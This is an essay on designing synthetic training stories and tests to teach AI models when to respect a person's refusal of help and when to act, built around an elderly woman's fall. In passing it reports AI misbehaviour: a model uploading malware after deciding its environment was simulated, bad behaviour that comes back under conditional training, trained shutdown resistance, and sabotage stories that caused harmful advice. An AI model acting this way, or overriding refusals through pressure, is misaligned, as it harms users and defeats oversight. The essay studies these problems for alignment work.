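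- A third option costs nothing. The AI remembers that the neighbour is a brain surgeon with a portable scanner, who would love to pop round.
- The refuser is a fool. She says that blood thinners make the skull stronger and that doctors invented concussion to sell beds.
- The narrator gives the verdict. "The AI understood that letting her choose was the deepest kind of care."

All of these except the surgeon's scanner are fairly common in life, so a writer needn't ban them. People change their minds, and most scans of people like her would show nothing. The harm comes from repetition. If she agrees in the end in every story, the model gets no examples of an AI accepting a refusal, and it may learn to use patience as a way to overcome one.

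A third option with no drawbacks is the hardest flaw to spot, because a good protector should look for alternatives. The nurse and the night checks are a real third option, but they protect the patient less well than hospital would. The story should make this clear, perhaps by having the nurse tell her, "I can't see inside your head from here, and neither can that machine."

Making her foolish turns a disagreement about values into a mistake that the AI can correct. A writer who favours autonomy can make the dilemma too easy in the other direction by making her serene, wise and unafraid of death after a long life, so that no reader would want to force her to go to hospital. She is a better test if she is cross, a bit stubborn and afraid of another eleven hours in a corridor, because a reader can then want to overrule her.

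### What models write when left alone

Models write most training stories, and there is good evidence that their stories tend towards harmony. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, 11,800 in all. In the stories for nearly every country, someone in a small town solves a minor problem by reviving old traditions and organising a community event. In one of the Palestinian stories, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp. The villagers paint murals and hold vigils, the world takes notice, and a peace agreement lets them go home.

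Rettberg and Wigers used a one-line prompt and a small, older model, and they leave open whether the prompt caused the similarity. But newer models given fuller prompts write in similar ways. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,272 human short stories with stories that five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, wrote from the same premises. The AI stories spelled out their themes more, often through comments by the narrator. They also had tidier plots and made the main character's choices less morally ambiguous.

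Models also write stories with predictable endings. In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stopped stories at successive sentences and had a model guess the ending 100 times at each point. In the last fifth of a story, the guesses were wrong 61% of the time for *New Yorker* fiction but only 22% of the time for stories by ten leading models. In a fall story with this fault, the reader would know long before the ending that the woman was going to be fine.

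An AI editor may not notice that a story is too predictable. On a popular benchmark, an AI judge scored stories by leading models above the *New Yorker* fiction. A detailed plan of what to withhold from the reader and when did help, closing about half the gap in unpredictability between the models' stories and the magazine's.

The stories are also alike. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) showed people a story written by a model and asked which of two others was closer to it. When the choice was between a different model's story and a human's, people chose the model's 91% of the time. Showing models the earlier stories and telling them to write something as different as possible barely helped. In Hamilton and Mimno's *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), four models wrote 20,000 stories with almost no instructions, and half contained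 a lighthouse. A developer who orders a thousand fall stories could get a thousand versions of the same story, all teaching the same lesson.

Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, argue that models write kitsch because of how developers train them. Readers in their study found model-written stories kitschier than human ones, once the analysis accounted for how each reader defined kitsch. Stories about a loving protector are particularly at risk of kitsch because they encourage warm feelings that nothing in the plot justifies.

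Hyperstition AI had a related problem with its short stories about benevolent beings, each of which had to illustrate three principles from Claude's constitution. Some principles were hard to dramatise. The obvious antagonist for a story against racism is a flagrant racist, and for a story about preventing human extinction it is a mad villain who wants to cause it. Such villains make the choice easy because no reader is tempted to side with them. The team only sometimes found a way around this.

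A story about respecting a refusal has no obvious villain, since the woman and the AI both want her to be all right. A model that relies on villains will probably invent one, such as a greedy son or a callous paramedic. Models also plot badly without guidance, as Aaron Silverbook found with the novels, so the writer should probably decide the ending before the model starts writing.

### Three endings to one night

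Suppose that at nine on Wednesday evening the AI warned the woman fairly, and she understood and refused. She agreed to the nurse and the checks, and to an ambulance if she stopped answering. In one ending, she is well:

> At eight she asks for toast. "Told you," she says. The AI tells her it's glad, and reads her the list of signs again.

In another, she dies:

> At four she doesn't answer. The AI calls the ambulance, as they agreed, and unlocks the door. She dies on Friday. A surgeon tells her daughter that a scan on Wednesday night would have saved her.

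In the last, nobody learns whether hospital would have helped:

> At four she doesn't answer, and the AI calls the ambulance. She comes home three weeks later with a weak left hand. Her daughter asks whether going in on Wednesday would have spared her that. "It might have," the surgeon says. "I've seen it go both ways."

The decision at nine o'clock is the same in all three, as are the risk, the warning and the answer. But if she is well, most readers will think the AI was right to accept her refusal, and some will think it overreacted. If she dies, many of the same readers will think it should have called an ambulance at nine.

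Psychologists call this outcome bias. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for clearly correct. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The students, who knew these odds, gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

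The gap was 0.75 when the man chose the operation himself and 1.00 when he didn't. In a matching case about liver surgery, the gap was about the same whoever decided, so the smaller gap may not mean that people judge a patient's own decision more fairly. Across the five studies, participants who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings, but outcomes affected them anyway. Twenty students is a tiny sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a replication with 692 people, found the same effect.

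One explanation Baron and Hershey offer is that a bad outcome draws attention to the arguments against the decision. After the woman dies, a reader remembers the blood thinner but forgets the corridor. They also found that people judging gambles for money thought better of a choice if the rejected option turned out badly. So the surgeon's remark that a scan would have saved her changes the reader's judgment of the AI, even though the AI couldn't have known this.

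The ending with the weak hand doesn't include that information, so readers who want to judge the AI have to go back to nine o'clock and ask what it knew then. This makes it the best of the three for teaching how to decide. But if every story ended with a surgeon shrugging, a model could learn that consequences don't matter much.

Even when a decision was sound, its outcome may still properly affect how the person who made it should feel. Philosophers call it moral luck when our moral judgment of someone depends on things they couldn't control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bill, who is driving safely when a seven-year-old boy sleds under his car and dies. Bill isn't at fault, but most of us would be disturbed if he said he had nothing to feel guilty about and owed the boy's parents no apology. Williams called the appropriate feeling "agent-regret", the regret of someone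 who took part in a harm rather than just witnessing it.

The AI is in a similar position if the woman dies, although it didn't cause the bleed. Her daughter asks why it didn't call an ambulance on Wednesday. "I followed her instructions" would be accurate but cold. "I should have made her go" sounds more caring, but it implies the AI was wrong to respect her decision. It could answer, "She understood the risk and she said no. I wanted her to go, and I wish she had." Then it can help the daughter find the phone numbers of her mother's friends.

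A death therefore changes what the AI owes afterwards, but not whether it decided well. A story in which she dies can teach this, as long as the AI neither defends itself nor says it decided wrongly.

### A story that made children more honest

A moral story's ending can also affect whether it changes children's behaviour at all. In *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?*, Lee, Talwar and colleagues (2014) told 268 children aged three to seven not to peek at a toy, then left each of them alone with it for a minute. Most children peeked. An experimenter then returned, read the child a story and asked whether they had peeked.

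Hearing "Pinocchio" or "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", in which liars suffer for lying, did not significantly change whether children who had peeked lied about it, compared with hearing "The Tortoise and the Hare". The story of George Washington and the cherry tree, in which young George admits to cutting down the tree and his father praises him for telling the truth, cut the odds of lying to about a third of what they were after the tortoise story.

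The effect disappeared in a second experiment with 60 more children, when the researchers changed the ending. In the new version, George lies, and his father finds out, takes away his axe and tells him how disappointed he is.

Lee and colleagues call the effect modest, since lying fell by only about 18%, and they measured it only within minutes of the story. The experimenter had also told the children to be like George. The study tested children, and a language model doesn't share a child's wish to please a parent, so the results don't show how a model would respond to either version of the story.

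The study seems to favour happy endings for human readers, which would be a problem if happy endings also mislead. But George's story ends well because of how his father responds to his honesty, even though the cherry tree stays cut down. A fall story can end well in the same way, without giving the woman a clean scan. In the version with the weak hand, she slips in the bath two months later and tells the AI straight away because it listened to her last time.

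### Matching endings to the odds

A writer producing many stories also has to decide how often each ending should occur. One answer is to copy the real odds. On the numbers assumed for the fall case, they would look like this for every 1,000 women:

| | At home, with the nurse and night checks | In hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No bleed | 970 | 970 |
| A bleed, and she survives | 18 | 24 |
| A bleed, and she dies | 12 | 6 |

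Baron and Hershey give a reason to do so. When the odds are already known, the outcome of a single decision is no evidence of its quality. But someone who faces a series of similar decisions with unknown odds can reasonably learn from outcomes, just as someone can estimate the share of red cards in an unfamiliar deck by drawing from it. A model that trains on a thousand stories about a fall is in much the same position. It may come to overestimate the danger and press real users too hard if the woman dies in half of the stories, or learn that refusing is safe if she never dies.

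A fair warning tells the woman that about 97 in 100 women like her have no bleed, so everyone expects that she will probably be fine in the morning. This answers the most obvious objection to such stories, which is that the model learns to ignore its own warnings because 97% of the women are unharmed. That would be a serious problem if the AI had told her that she was in grave danger.

The complaint that the model would see too few emergencies is harder to answer. Twelve deaths and 18 rescues in a thousand stories give it little practice at noticing slurred speech at four in the morning. A developer would want emergencies to appear more often in the stories than they do in life. A character in the extra stories could mention that the case is unusual, but the model might learn more from how often emergencies appear than from that remark.

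The odds are also uncertain, and nobody has figures for most of the other situations a protective character might face. Fiction has never reflected how often things really happen, and a model trained on thousands of detective novels presumably doesn't learn from them that murders happen in most country houses.

So exact matching is probably not worth the effort. It matters more that the endings don't implicitly favour one choice. In the table, the choice between home and hospital changes the outcome for only six women in 1,000. If the woman is always fine when an AI accepts her refusal and always traumatised when an AI overrides it, the stories greatly exaggerate that difference. In some stories, the override should save a life. It would still be wrong given what the AI knew and what the woman had said. A model trained only on failed overrides will learn to avoid them because they fail, rather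 than because they are wrong.

Many stories can avoid the problem by ending before anyone knows the outcome. A scene that ends at half past nine, while the woman is bargaining over the number of checks, shows the whole decision without an outcome to distort it.

### The case for simple lessons

A developer could fairly object that this subtlety is wasted on a language model. Geodesic's dense, repetitive documents reduced misaligned answers far more than Hyperstition's stories did, and Hyperstition's own team came to favour something closer to television for toddlers. The cherry-tree story is very simple. Subtle stories can also teach the wrong lesson. Readers of literary fiction know that an unresolved ending invites thought, but a model might learn from it that either choice is acceptable.

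This objection is right about some lessons. A story doesn't need moral ambiguity to show that the AI shouldn't threaten the woman or invent a symptom, or to show her turning down a cold compress. Plain, repeated examples are probably the best way to teach these things.

Harder cases are different because the model has to apply the lesson to situations that no story covered. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on refusals to misbehave worked much better when the assistant explained its reasons. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tested the same idea on a small scale, using models with about 4 billion parameters. The trained behaviours were putting the final answer in a box, showing concern for animals where relevant, and resisting shutdown. Each behaviour carried over to new situations better when the training included the reason for it than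 when it included only examples.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives weaker support. It examines training a model on bad examples together with an instruction that asks for bad behaviour, in the hope that the model will behave well without the instruction. When the instruction appeared again, DeepSeek-V3.1 misbehaved 18.4% of the time. The rate was 3.1% when the training examples included written-out reasoning, but it was also only 6.3% when they kept just the empty space where the reasoning had been, so the reasons themselves may account for a small part of the improvement.

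None of these studies compared stories that show the downside of a choice with stories that hide it. They support giving reasons, which a simple story can also do. They count against stories in which the AI does the right thing and the narrator approves without explaining why.

A verdict in a story can look like a reason. "The AI knew that respecting her was the kindest thing it could do" is a verdict, because it mentions nothing that weighs against accepting her refusal. Another version might read, "It was her head, and she had understood what might be wrong with it. The AI thought about the hours until morning and wished she would go." This version shows both why the AI accepted her refusal and what worried it. A model that has seen both considerations might notice when the balance between them changes, for example when she can no longer say what might be wrong with her head.

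A set of stories could repeat the same reason in a hundred settings, with a diabetic who wants cake, a climber who won't turn back and a widower who refuses a carer, and still let some of these characters come to harm.

### Whether the AI character may be wrong

Dearnaley's ideal character is wiser than nearly everyone, so it is hardly ever wrong. If the AI in every story is right about the danger, everyone who refuses its help is making a mistake, and the AI is only being gracious when it accepts the refusal. Real systems will misjudge people, and a model that has never read about an AI admitting an error may handle its own errors badly.

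But bad examples can transfer even when they are rare. A hundred stories of subtle sabotage among 6,000 were enough to make GPT-4.1 give harmful advice to rude users. Hamilton and Mimno found a similar but harmless effect when they looked for the source of the lighthouses in model-written fiction. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data of OLMo 3, an open model, contained any of the 11 words that dominate such fiction, or less than 4%. The words were more common in the later stages, where training rewards preferred answers, so the rewards may have mattered more than the number of stories. Either way, a writer can't assume that a few flawed characters will have no effect.

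However, on a benchmark that partly measures respect for human agency, OpenAI's model trained on text about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on text about good AIs. OpenAI connects this with other research in which undesirable text helped a model, especially when the training marked the text as undesirable. This would be a reason to include flawed characters, as long as the story makes the flaw clear. But *Conditional misalignment* warns that such methods can hide bad behaviour rather than remove it, so that it reappears when a conversation resembles the training. For example, if the training stories were about elderly women who have fallen, a model could learn to be overbearing only with them.

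The kind of fault probably matters more than the number of faulty characters. The helpers in the sabotage stories meant harm and concealed it. If a model learns from a story what sort of character would act that way, a story about an AI that misjudges a situation, admits the mistake and corrects it should affect the model very differently. No experiment seems to have tested this, so the safest course is to give the AI character errors of fact or judgment, but no malice, resentment or concealment.

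Suppose that at two in the morning the AI takes the woman's "Wednesday" as a sign of confusion and calls an ambulance without asking anything else. She sits up, furious, and tells it exactly where she is and what happened to her head. The AI calls the dispatcher back, explains that she is awake and has refused the ambulance, and tells the woman, "I called too soon. I should have asked you another question, and I'm sorry."

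The AI admits fault in this apology because it did wrong, and expressing only regret would be an evasion. When it spoke to the daughter after the woman's death, it expressed regret without confessing to a mistake, because it hadn't made one. A model that reads both scenes can learn to distinguish regret from an admission of fault. When the AI wakes the woman again at four o'clock, it asks her three questions before it decides anything.

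## Producing a set of stories and testing what it taught

A developer who wants a thousand scenes like these needs a written brief so that the people or models writing them follow the same standard for what the AI should do. The natural starting point is the developer's existing document on how its models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec. Both address autonomy and paternalism.

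### What the constitution asks for

Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026 and introduced it in *Claude's new constitution*. Applied to the ordinary fall case, the constitution fairly clearly implies that the AI should warn the woman and then accept her refusal. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make choices about matters that are theirs to decide, even if they may harm themselves. If someone wants to do something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern, but the decision is theirs. Claude should also care about people's long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

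The constitution also rules out false urgency, threats and exploiting people's emotions, even when the business that built the product asks for them. An editor can check any line of dialogue against the constitution's test for manipulation. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, or expects them to be upset to find out, it is probably manipulating them.

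The passages on autonomy also give writers no test of whether someone is able to decide. Consent appears alongside probability and severity in a list of eight factors that affect how much weight a possible harm should get. If consent is just one factor to weigh, the AI can again decide to send the ambulance.

Emergencies are harder still. Where someone's life is at risk, Claude should always point them to emergency services or give basic safety information. That covers telling the woman which number to ring, but not whether to ring it for her. When Claude is considering departing from what people want, Anthropic prefers "the most cautious action available", such as raising concerns or declining to continue. This is sensible for an AI that thinks it has found evidence of fraud, but if the woman is unconscious, she can't hear the AI's concerns, and declining to continue is the dangerous option.

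Anthropic also tells Claude that it doesn't have to be the line of defence against every possible error. But the AI may be that line of defence at two in the morning in a house where she lives alone. Most people would still conclude from the constitution that the AI should call, since Anthropic says an unhelpful response is never automatically safe. A brief still has to spell this out, because the stories are supposed to teach the judgment that readers of the constitution are assumed to have.

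The constitution also doesn't cover the position of the woman's son. It lets businesses that deploy Claude restrict what Claude does, but not turn Claude against the basic interests of the people using it. An instruction to call an ambulance after any fall serves one of the woman's interests and overrides another.

### What the Model Spec asks for

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the document has been reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new version also adds principles meant to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act.

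The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the Model Spec's passage on paternalism in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI doesn't want a model to decide privately what someone "really" wants. The model can raise consequences the person has overlooked and help them think, but it may not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as one they have already made. This rules out one of the most tempting arguments for overriding the woman, that she will thank the AI tomorrow.

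Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example that works like a small Ulysses contract. A user has asked ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate fondant. ChatGPT should ask one question, and place the order if the user confirms the exception. If the user orders cupcakes for their child's class, ChatGPT shouldn't ask at all. OpenAI favors the user's present choice over the earlier request, as the AI should while the woman can still decide. The example doesn't cover a person who may be too confused to confirm anything.

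Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. This is the same easy-lesson problem, but in the document a writer would work from.

The two companies also differ about why an AI should help. Anthropic wants Claude to care about the people it talks to. OpenAI states in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. It wants models to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A character that has made protecting people its mission fits poorly with this approach. A writer working for OpenAI could have the woman give the AI the job herself, perhaps by asking it, on the day it arrives, to keep an eye on her.

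The brief therefore has to add its own rules. If someone validly refuses an option, the AI can't take it, however much danger that person is in. The AI presumes that an adult can decide, but it acts at once if someone in serious danger can't answer. Relatives can't consent for a competent adult.

### How Anthropic produces its documents

Anthropic has published much of its production method, including some of the prompts. For the first experiment with stories, Kutasov and colleagues gave a base model a prompt formatted as a document. The document begins with the constitution, followed by an explanation that Anthropic asked Claude to write stories about superintelligent AI. It then introduces one story, giving its length and noting that the AI in it embodies the constitution, and ends with a title. The base model continues the document by writing the story.

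A writer of fall stories would want to change the word "superintelligent", because it tends to produce characters who are never wrong, and the AI in the woman's house can't know what she is thinking.

For a larger set of documents that imitate text from the internet, some of them fiction, Kutasov and colleagues used a branching process:

1. They write a preamble, which goes into the prompt at every later step. It explains the purpose and bans invented facts about the real world, since a model might learn them. It also asks for a mixture of tones, including criticism of the constitution.
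2. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
3. Claude splits each type into subtypes, which makes several thousand. One example is a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress.
4. Claude drafts the documents. It can write several of one subtype in a single session, which makes them more likely to differ.
5. A new instance of Claude reviews each draft against the constitution, lists the problems and rewrites it.
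6. Claude scores the results, and only documents that score well go into the training text.

The drafting prompt bans the names Chen, Johnson, Miller, Smith, Martinez, Sarah and Emily. Models use these names so often that they would otherwise appear throughout a large set of documents. Banning names is easy and probably worth doing, but it only removes repetition that someone has noticed. The developer of a set of fall stories would need a longer list that includes lighthouses and perhaps blood thinners.

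Another rule is that when a document quotes Claude or another real model, everything the model says must fit the constitution, because an example of misbehaviour could teach Claude that this is how it behaves. A writer could probably still include a fictional AI that calls an ambulance too soon and apologises. Anthropic accepts that Claude will sometimes make mistakes in grey areas, and owning up to a mistake fits the constitution well.

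The rewriting pass may matter more than any other step. Kutasov and colleagues tested its effect using transcripts of Claude giving advice, which they produced in a similar way. When they left out the final rewrite, the trained model's misbehaviour rate rose from about 1% to 19%. They didn't run the same comparison on stories.

The rewrite is also a risk for fall stories, because the reviser has instructions to make each document as aligned as possible and models already tend to write tidy plots and spell out themes. In trying to improve a story, the reviser could easily have the woman change her mind or give the AI a wise remark at the end. The developer should tell the reviser which facts to leave alone, including her decision and the ending, and then check that they haven't changed.

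### Whether people or models should write the stories

Models wrote all the sets of stories described so far. Roger Dearnaley hoped for a large body of fiction by many authors, but there seems to be no public record of a developer paying human authors to write stories about well-behaved AIs for training.

Cost is the obvious reason to have a model write the stories. Anthropic's 12,000 stories came to about 30 million tokens, or roughly 22.5 million words. Paying human writers 8 cents a word, a common minimum rate for professional short science fiction, would have cost $1.8 million. Using a model would cost about $3,600, assuming a price of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and a 40,000-token constitution that the model reads three times per story, for the draft, the rewrite and the score. Most of that cost comes from rereading the constitution.

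Human authors would make the set more varied, since stories by different models are so alike. A hundred authors would also disagree about the woman. Some would make her funny, and others would privately think the AI should have called the ambulance, and those authors might write the best stories in the set.

In most ways, the developer has more control over the stories when a model writes them than when people do. If the developer finds a mistake in the brief, a model can redo every story overnight. Human authors would need longer, though one of them might have noticed the mistake first. The developer would also need the authors' permission to train on their work, and a way to know that they hadn't used a chatbot to write it.

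A mixture of commissioned and model-written stories seems best, though this is a guess, since nobody has compared the two as training text. Sixty commissioned stories of 1,500 words would cost $7,200 at the same rate. Models could then write variations that keep an author's characters and setting but change the fact that decides the case.

### A grid of cases

Anthropic's branching process varies the kind of document, but a set of fall stories also needs to vary the situation. A writer can do this systematically by changing a few features of the fall case:

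- whether the woman can decide (yes, doubtful or no)
- how severe the harm would be (mild or severe)
- whether it could be undone (yes or no)
- who is at risk (the woman or someone else)
- who turns out to be right (the AI, the woman, or nobody ever knows)

The first four features determine what the AI should do and give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 different decisions. Here are eight of them:

| Situation | Can she decide? | Possible harm | Who is at risk | What the AI should do |
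| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She has hit her head and refuses hospital | Yes | Severe, permanent | Her | Accept this, and offer a nurse and night checks |
| The same, but her answers are slow and muddled | Doubtful | Severe, permanent | Her | Help her to answer, ask again, suggest a nurse |
| She has stopped responding | No | Severe, permanent | Her | Call an ambulance at once |
| She may have broken her wrist and wants to wait until morning | Yes | Severe, but it mends | Her | Explain the risk of waiting, then help her rest it |
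| She has cut her eyebrow and doesn't want stitches | Yes | Mild, but it leaves a scar | Her | Mention the scar once |
| She has advanced dementia and won't have a plaster on a graze | No | Mild, and it heals | Her | Leave it, and offer again later |
| She is dizzy and about to drive | Yes | Severe, permanent | Other people on the road | Offer a taxi, and ring the police if she drives off |
| Her hose is flooding next door's cellar and she says to leave it | Yes | Severe, but repairable | The neighbour | Tell the neighbour |

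The last feature, who turns out to be right, should never change what the AI does. It is included so that a model can't learn the right decision from the ending.

Using all 24 decisions equally often would make the set lopsided. The AI should act without the woman's agreement in about eight of them, where the harm is severe and either she can't decide or someone else is in danger, and should hold back or keep asking in the other 16. The writer can correct this by using the first eight twice, which makes 32 decisions. With three endings for each decision and 60 different settings, there would be 5,760 stories. At Anthropic's average length, that is about 14 million tokens, as many as in the stories from its first experiment.

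Most of the 60 settings shouldn't involve falls or elderly women. The same decisions arise with a diver who ignores a dive computer, a farmer who won't leave before a flood, or a man who insists on sending money to someone he met online.

### Two stories that differ in one fact

The grid also makes it easy to write stories in pairs. The two stories should be as alike as possible, apart from one fact that reverses what the AI ought to do. This pair takes place on the morning after the fall. Both stories begin the same way:

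> At ten to five on Thursday morning she comes downstairs in her coat. The AI asks where she is going. "The bakery," she says. "I start at five. And don't fuss, I'm not going to any hospital."

The first continues:

> She has worked there on Thursdays since she retired. The AI asks whether anyone will be with her if she feels ill. "Nadia," she says. It reminds her of the signs to watch for and turns on the porch light so she can see the step.

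And the second:

> The bakery closed in 1988. The AI tells her so, and asks what year it is. She tells it not to be silly and says they'll be waiting for her. It calls an ambulance, as she agreed it could if she got badly confused, and tells her it has. Then it asks her what they used to bake first.

She says the same words at the door in both stories, so to get both right, a model's response has to depend on whether what she says is true. A model that learned to comply whenever "hospital" follows "not", or to distrust irritable women in coats, would get one of the stories wrong.

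The two stories in a longer pair tend to diverge as a model writes them, and the confused woman may sound vague from the first line. To check for this, the developer can delete the deciding fact and everything after it, then have another model predict what the AI will do. If its predictions are right much more than half the time, something else in the story reveals the answer. Both stories also have to pass the scoring step, because if the scorer tends to reject the version where the AI calls the ambulance, the set will teach only restraint.

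### A short checklist for reviewers

A reviewer, whether a person or a model, could ask these questions about each story:

1. Which fact decides the case, and does the reader learn it before the AI acts?
2. If the AI asks permission, would a different answer have changed anything?
3. Does the AI say anything that would embarrass it if she knew why it was saying it?
4. After a refusal, is any help missing that she didn't refuse?
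5. Is the AI as friendly to her afterwards as it was before?
6. With the ending covered up, would the AI's decision still look reasonable?
7. Has somebody checked the medicine?

The sixth is hard for a reviewer who has already read the ending, so it works better if one reviewer reads only the first part of the story and another reads all of it.

### A test that catches both failures

Developers have to test what the stories taught, because good stories don't guarantee a good model any more than good principles do. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic's think tank, the Anthropic Institute, said at an event that he wouldn't claim Claude follows everything in its constitution all the time. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI likewise admits its current models don't fully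 reflect the new Model Spec.

Suppose the test has 200 scenes in which a valid refusal should stand, and 200 in which the AI should act. In the first kind, the model overreaches if it does what the person refused, or gets a yes by pressure. In the second, it neglects the person if it doesn't act in time. Here is how some imaginary models would do:

| Model | Overreach, out of 200 | Neglect, out of 200 | Right overall |
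| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always defers | 0 | 200 | 50% |
| Always acts | 200 | 0 | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Usually defers | 10 | 80 | 77.5% |
| Errs equally both ways | 40 | 40 | 80% |

The model that always defers would get a perfect score on a test with only the first kind of scene, even though it never helps an unconscious person. The overall score can also mislead, because the last two models score almost the same even though one of them fails to help in 40% of the scenes where help is due. Developers should always report the two failure rates separately.

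The refusal scenes also need a second mark for whether the model went on offering the help that the person hadn't refused. Otherwise, a model can pass by saying "I respect your decision" and nothing else, which is how the silent AI neglected the woman all night.

The model should act in these scenes by using tools, such as a phone or a door lock, instead of picking an answer from a list, because models in the trading-ship experiment kept endorsing the charter in conversation after they had mostly stopped following it. Some refusal scenes should also require an action, such as cancelling an ambulance.

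### How many scenes the test needs

Suppose one model overreaches in 20% of refusal scenes and another in 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none, the developer needs about n scenes per model, where:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.12, this is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0064, or about 325. A slightly more exact formula gives 329, so 330 is a reasonable target. With only 200 scenes, the chance of detecting the difference is just under 60%, though 200 would be enough to tell 20% from 10%.

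These are 330 refusal scenes, and the developer needs another 330 that call for action, for a total of 660. The formula assumes that the scenes are independent. A test made of near-copies would need many more, because twenty versions of the same fall provide little more information than one. The test usually needs fewer scenes if both models answer the same ones and the developer compares the results scene by scene.

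Adding more scenes doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If the developer trains each model only once, the gap between 20% and 12% could come from chance rather than the stories. Training each version three times would give some idea of how much the results vary by chance.

### Scenes that the model hasn't practised

The test scenes should not closely resemble the stories, because a model can improve in familiar situations without behaving better elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations like those in their test lowered the misbehaviour rate on that test but not on a separate automated audit. At least half of the scenes should therefore use settings that appear in none of the stories.

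The AI's name matters too. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI was called Claude than when it had another name. A household device would probably have a brand name, so the test should use several names.

A model may also guess that it is being tested. Harvard Gazette reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that the internet it was using was simulated, and uploaded malware to a real public software library. A model that thinks the woman is imaginary might not call the ambulance, or might respect her refusal only because it thinks it is being graded. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, models should treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation. A developer could at least compare scenes where the model's reasoning mentions a test with scenes where it doesn't.

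### Control stories and later training

If the trained model does better than it did before, the stories may still not have improved it for the reason their writer intended. OpenAI found that documents about badly behaved AIs sometimes helped as much as documents about good ones, or more. The developer needs several versions of the model, each with the same amount of extra text:

| Extra text | Why it is there |
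| --- | --- |
| General text without stories | Shows how the model behaves without them |
| Neutral stories, with the same woman and AI but no danger | Shows whether any pleasant story about an AI has the effect |
| Stories of AIs that overreach | Shows whether any story on the subject has the effect |
| Stories in which the AI always holds back | Shows whether restraint alone leads to neglect |
| Stories from the whole grid | The version the developer hopes will work |
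| Essays about the same cases | Shows whether fiction adds anything |

If the model trained on overreaching AIs improved as much as the one trained on the grid, the grid's careful decisions would have added nothing. The most interesting comparison may be between the restraint stories and the grid. If the worry about omission bias is right, the restraint stories should reduce overreach but increase neglect, while the grid should reduce both. The models trained on overreaching AIs are for research only, and the developer shouldn't release them.

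The developer then gives all six versions the same ordinary chat training and tests them. It should test them again after reinforcement learning, because the effect of such documents has survived some kinds of reinforcement learning and mostly faded under others. Ideally it would try two kinds, one that rewards harmless behaviour and one that rewards only success at mathematics and coding. With three runs of each version and tests at all three points, the models would answer 35,640 scenes.

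Reinforcement learning could also teach the AI the opposite of what the stories teach. A scoring system that rewards harmlessness might give the AI a lower score for letting an injured woman stay at home. The scorer can also be less reliable than people expect. When Kutasov and colleagues used the model that scores Claude's replies in training to choose examples of good behaviour, it did worse than another model given written instructions. So before reinforcement learning, the developer should run some of the grid's stories through the scorer and check that it gives the higher score to the right half of each pair.

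### What existing benchmarks cover

No well-known benchmark seems to measure both failures in this way, but three come close to parts of it.

HumanAgencyBench, which Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues published in 2025, is the benchmark most relevant to overreach. It measures six habits that support people's control over their lives, such as asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and not manipulating the user's values. The models they tested showed low to moderate support for agency. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so a good average can hide the fault a fall story is meant to prevent. The benchmark has no scenes in which leaving the decision to the user would be neglect.

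AIRiskDilemmas, from *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), makes models choose between values in situations that involve risks such as power-seeking, and the researchers use the choices to rank each model's values. They found that these rankings helped to predict risky behaviour, including on a different benchmark. Even care, which sounds harmless, had some predictive power, which is a useful warning for anyone writing about loving protectors. But a ranking of values can't show whether a model knows when a refusal is valid. In one story the woman at the door in her coat needs the AI to respect her refusal, and in the other she needs it to call for help.

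ManagerBench has the most useful design because it tests for both too little caution, when people could be harmed, and too much, when only objects could be. However, its scenarios are business decisions in which nobody turns down help. A developer could keep both tests but replace the objects with people who have understood the danger and refused help.
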